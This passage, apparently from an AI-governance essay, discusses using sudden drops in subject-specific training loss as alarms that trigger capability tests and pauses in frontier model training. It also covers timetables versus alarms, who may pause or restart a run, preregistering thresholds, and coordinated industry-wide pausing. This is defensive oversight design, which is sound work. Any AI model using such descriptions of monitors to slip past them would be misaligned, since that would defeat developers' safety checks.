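|---|---|---|
| 1 | One subject's loss falls well below its forecast | Keeps the checkpoints on both sides and repeats the measurement on different text |
| 2 | The fall persists and none of the innocent causes explains it | Runs quick automated tests on both checkpoints |
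| 3 | The quick tests show a large gain in a dangerous subject | Starts full tests and tightens security around the model |
| 4 | The full tests put the model near a danger threshold, or can't finish before training could take it there | Pauses the run |

Level 1 has to happen promptly. The K2 Team later deleted most of its checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Without an alarm, a team would probably delete the checkpoints closest to a sudden change before anyone thought to test them.

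At level 2, testing the earlier checkpoint matters as much as testing the later one. If both checkpoints can do the task, the ability is not new and the usual tests have missed it. Quick tests should also measure the loss on correct answers, since a model may be close to solving a problem that it still fails.

A pause makes sense mainly when training would otherwise get ahead of the full tests and the model could be dangerous even without being released. Whether a developer can afford automatic pauses depends on the false-alarm rate. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle for three days costs about $2.9 million. One such pause per run is a modest expense for a frontier developer, but 120 false alarms would cost about $350 million and stop training for almost a year. The four levels avoid this because chance fluctuations should rarely get past level 2.

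### Alarms or a fixed timetable?

A developer could also ignore the loss and test the model at fixed intervals. Outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to the timetable, no forecast is needed, and the tests can cover abilities that barely affect the loss. However, a new ability that appears between tests could go unnoticed until the next one.

Suppose the developer runs quick tests of dangerous abilities every 10,000 steps and an ability appears at a random moment. On average, 5,000 steps pass before the next test. Suppose the developer also measures subject loss every 1,000 steps and tests immediately if the alarm goes off. If the alarm catches 96% of such abilities at the first measurement, the average delay drops to about 700 steps. If it catches 11% and never catches the rest, the delay is still about 4,500 steps. The alarm therefore shortens the delay substantially only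 for abilities that clearly affect a subject's loss.

This is a strong argument for using loss to add tests but never to postpone them. An alarm that only adds tests can waste money, but every scheduled test still happens. If a developer skips a scheduled test because the loss looks smooth, they are more likely to miss abilities that don't show up in the loss. Total loss may not add much to a good timetable, since Hu and colleagues found that predictions of future test scores from past ones were usually more accurate without it. Nobody has run an equivalent trial with subject losses.

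The intervals don't have to be equal. The 2023 proposal to stop runs at any kink in the loss curve would shorten them exponentially once a run had used 10²² computing operations. Fixed thresholds like this go out of date quickly. By the usual estimate, pre-training the K2-Horizon flagship took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 200 times that threshold, and it was not among the largest runs of its time.

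The principle behind the proposal is sound, because models do things that no earlier model has done in the later part of a frontier run. A developer could begin frequent testing shortly before the new model's held-out loss reaches its predecessor's lowest value, with both losses measured on the same text and tokenization. Experience with the older model is a reasonable guide until the new model passes that value. An unexpected fall in the loss on a subject then deserves more attention, because there is no precedent for what the model might do.

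### Who can stop the run, and who can move the threshold?

The lower levels of response can be automatic, but a person has to decide on a long pause. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep the people who assess models separate from those who build them. It also describes separating the assessors from the people who make the final decision. Those decision-makers should have the authority to stop training and formal responsibility for any risk they accept. Separating the roles protects assessors from some of the pressure to finish on time, but the decision-makers still face it.

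Making a pause easier to start than to end could limit that pressure. The assessment team could be authorized to stop a run for up to three days on its own, while restarting it early would require a written reason from a named executive. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' actions already has a similar default. For a loss alarm, the default should apply only after quick tests have supported the signal.

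Developers might also loosen the thresholds, and false alarms would give them a good excuse. Suppose a run contains two real jumps and the monitor catches both. If it also raises 120 false alarms, only about one alarm in 60 is real, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them. If it raises just one false alarm, two out of three are real. A monitor that is too sensitive can therefore be less safe than a less sensitive one.

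Writing down the criteria before the run would help. The Frontier Model Forum describes this practice, called preregistration, as a way to prevent developers from adjusting their standards after seeing the results. It warns that preregistration is sometimes unsuitable, because problems with a new test often appear only when somebody runs it.

Loss thresholds are more prone to this problem than most, because a developer has a legitimate reason to reset them whenever the training data changes. Banning resets would make the monitor useless after the first new data mix, so a better rule would specify in advance how to reset the threshold. For example, it could state how many measurements on the new data the developer must collect and what false-alarm rate it must aim for. Someone outside the development team could approve each reset and record any alarms that the old threshold would have raised.

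### Pausing together

Much of the pressure to ignore an alarm comes from competitors, who keep training while one developer investigates. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that frontier developers should stop together when one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous ability:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models.
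3. The other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also pause publication of related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because the measure is so intrusive, but they don't specify what it should be or which models count as similar.

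They describe four ways to organise the scheme. It could be voluntary and depend on public pressure, or be based on an agreement between developers. A single auditor could test all the developers' models under contracts that require a pause, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Whistleblowers could expose developers who broke the rules. Contracts would add the threat of liability, and a law could impose fines.

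A change in loss would be a bad trigger for this scheme. If six developers each had one false alarm per run, every generation of models would cause six unnecessary industry-wide pauses. Competitors also couldn't easily check the signal, since each developer uses different training text and divides it into tokens differently. A failed test is easier to explain and to repeat on another company's model. Loss should therefore affect a coordinated pause only indirectly, by prompting one developer to run the tests sooner.

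Of the 51 experts who responded to a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing in principle is much easier than stopping a particular run, and the survey was about each developer's own conduct. To make pauses less disruptive, Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers plan other work for the idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

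The main legal obstacle they identify is competition law, because rival companies that agree to stop developing products may look like a cartel. They suggest that a third party could reduce this risk by receiving the results and notifying the other developers. An auditor in that position could also check that each loss alarm led to the promised tests, without giving competitors details of how a company trains its models.
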